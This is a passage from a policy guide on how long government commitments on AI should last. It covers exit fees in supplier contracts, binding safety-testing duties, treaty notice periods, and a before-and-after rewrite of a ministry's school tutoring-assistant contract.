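Investors and suppliers charge more when they are less certain that a commitment will last. Suppose a supplier spends $12 million adapting its assistant to a country's schools. Under a guaranteed five-year contract, it can recover that with $2.4 million a year. If the ministry may leave after two years, and both sides think there is a 50% chance it will, the supplier can expect 3.5 years of payments on average, so it needs about $3.4 million a year.

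The alternative is an exit fee. The annual payment stays at $2.4 million, and a ministry that leaves after two years pays the remaining $7.2 million. The table gives the totals for set-up costs, in millions of dollars.

| Terms | Ministry leaves after two years | Ministry stays five years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher annual payment, no exit fee | 6.9 | 17.1 | 12 |
| Lower annual payment, exit fee for what remains | 12 | 12 | 12 |

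The terms cost the same on average, so the ministry should choose based on how likely it is to leave. If it thinks leaving is less likely than the supplier does, the exit fee is the better deal. An exit fee of this size doesn't discourage leaving, because the ministry would pay the same $7.2 million in set-up costs by staying. A larger fee would create a switching cost, so officials can ask a supplier to show what it has spent and not yet recovered, and refuse to pay more than that. Ohio's exit fees for data centres apply the same idea, but there the company pays for leaving early.

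Some partners need a lasting commitment as well as money. A university will not appoint a permanent professor on a one-year grant, and a town may refuse to give up land for a project that the next minister could cancel. A government can make these partners a few firm promises and leave the rest open. It might guarantee salaries for five years but decide each year which computers to buy.

### Promises that work only because they bind

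A commitment is sometimes more useful because it is hard to undo. Suppose a law requires AI developers to test dangerous models before release. A company can pay outside testers $10 million a year or build its own laboratory for $30 million, which would pay for itself in three years. The company will build the laboratory and train people to run it if it expects the law to last, but not if it expects a repeal within two years. A safety requirement that everyone considers temporary can therefore produce less safety, even while it is in force, than one expected to last.

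Binding commitments also help when officials can predict the pressure to drop a rule. A later government might face a foreign competitor about to release a stronger model, or a large employer threatening to leave. Each exception could look reasonable at the time, and most of the people it put at risk would not know about it. Countries face the same problem in agreements with one another. If each agrees to limit a dangerous technology only because the others do, a right to leave overnight makes the agreement nearly worthless.

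Binding later governments is risky because the first government may be wrong. It cannot know what its successors will learn, and a binding rule aimed at the wrong danger would use up money and attention for years. The case for binding is strongest when dropping a rule by mistake could cause permanent harm but keeping it by mistake would only cost money. A duty to report serious accidents fits that description well, but a ban on a whole type of AI system fits less well because a mistaken ban could deny people a medical treatment.

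Drafters can often make a duty permanent and leave the method open to change. A law could require independent testing permanently while letting an agency change the tests each year. It could also let the agency tighten the tests on its own but require a legislative vote to weaken them. Such a duty should have a review date but no automatic expiry, because a lapse would favour the companies that oppose it.

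Agreements between countries can compromise by requiring a notice period, which lets a country leave but gives the others time to respond. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. AI models improve within months, so six months might be too short to prepare a defence, yet long enough for a country to fall behind if its rivals had already broken the agreement in secret.

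### One contract, before and after

The imaginary education ministry could rewrite its tutoring contract as follows.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length and scale | Every school uses the assistant for five years, and the contract then renews automatically. | Two hundred schools use it for one year. The ministry may then extend it to other schools, a year at a time, for up to four more years. |
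| Evidence | The supplier reports each year on pupils' progress. | A university compares reading scores with those of similar schools. The ministry may extend the contract only if scores are no lower than a limit set before the trial. |
| Records | The supplier stores all records securely. | Each term the supplier hands over records, lesson plans and assistant settings in a published format. One school a year practises moving them. |
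| Other products | Schools may not use a competing assistant. | At least a fifth of the schools use a second product, built on a different AI model. |
| Safety standard | The assistant meets the standard in force on the day of signing. | The assistant meets the regulator's latest standard within six months of any change. |
| Leaving early | The ministry pays all remaining fees. | The ministry pays only set-up costs that the supplier has not yet recovered, on a schedule attached to the contract. |
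| Warning signal | None. | If reading scores fall below the limit in any later year, no new school may join until the ministry publishes its decision. |
| Pupils' data | The ministry may approve new uses. | The supplier may never use the data for advertising or to train models. This duty outlasts the contract, and only parliament can relax it. |

The new contract costs more per pupil, and most schools wait a year for an assistant that may turn out to be good. A year may also be too short to reveal slow damage to reading, so measurement continues after the trial. The last clause is deliberately harder to change than the old one, because nobody can take back a child's data once a company has used it to train a model. A smaller ministry might drop the second product to save money, as long as it kept the yearly moving drill.

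Besides the four questions that apply to any AI measure, an official should be able to answer these before signing:

- What happens on the end date if nobody does anything?
- Who collects the evidence for the review, and who pays them?
- Does each decision date leave enough time to put the alternative in place?
- Has anybody practised leaving?
- Which duties should a later government find hard to drop, and why?

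Some warning signs tend to appear only after a commitment has begun:

- Supporters ask for an extension years before the end date.
- Officials change the pass mark after seeing the results.
- The exit fee is larger than the set-up costs that remain.
- Reviews arrive on time, but nobody has a budget to act on them.
- The second supplier's share shrinks until its product is no longer a real alternative.
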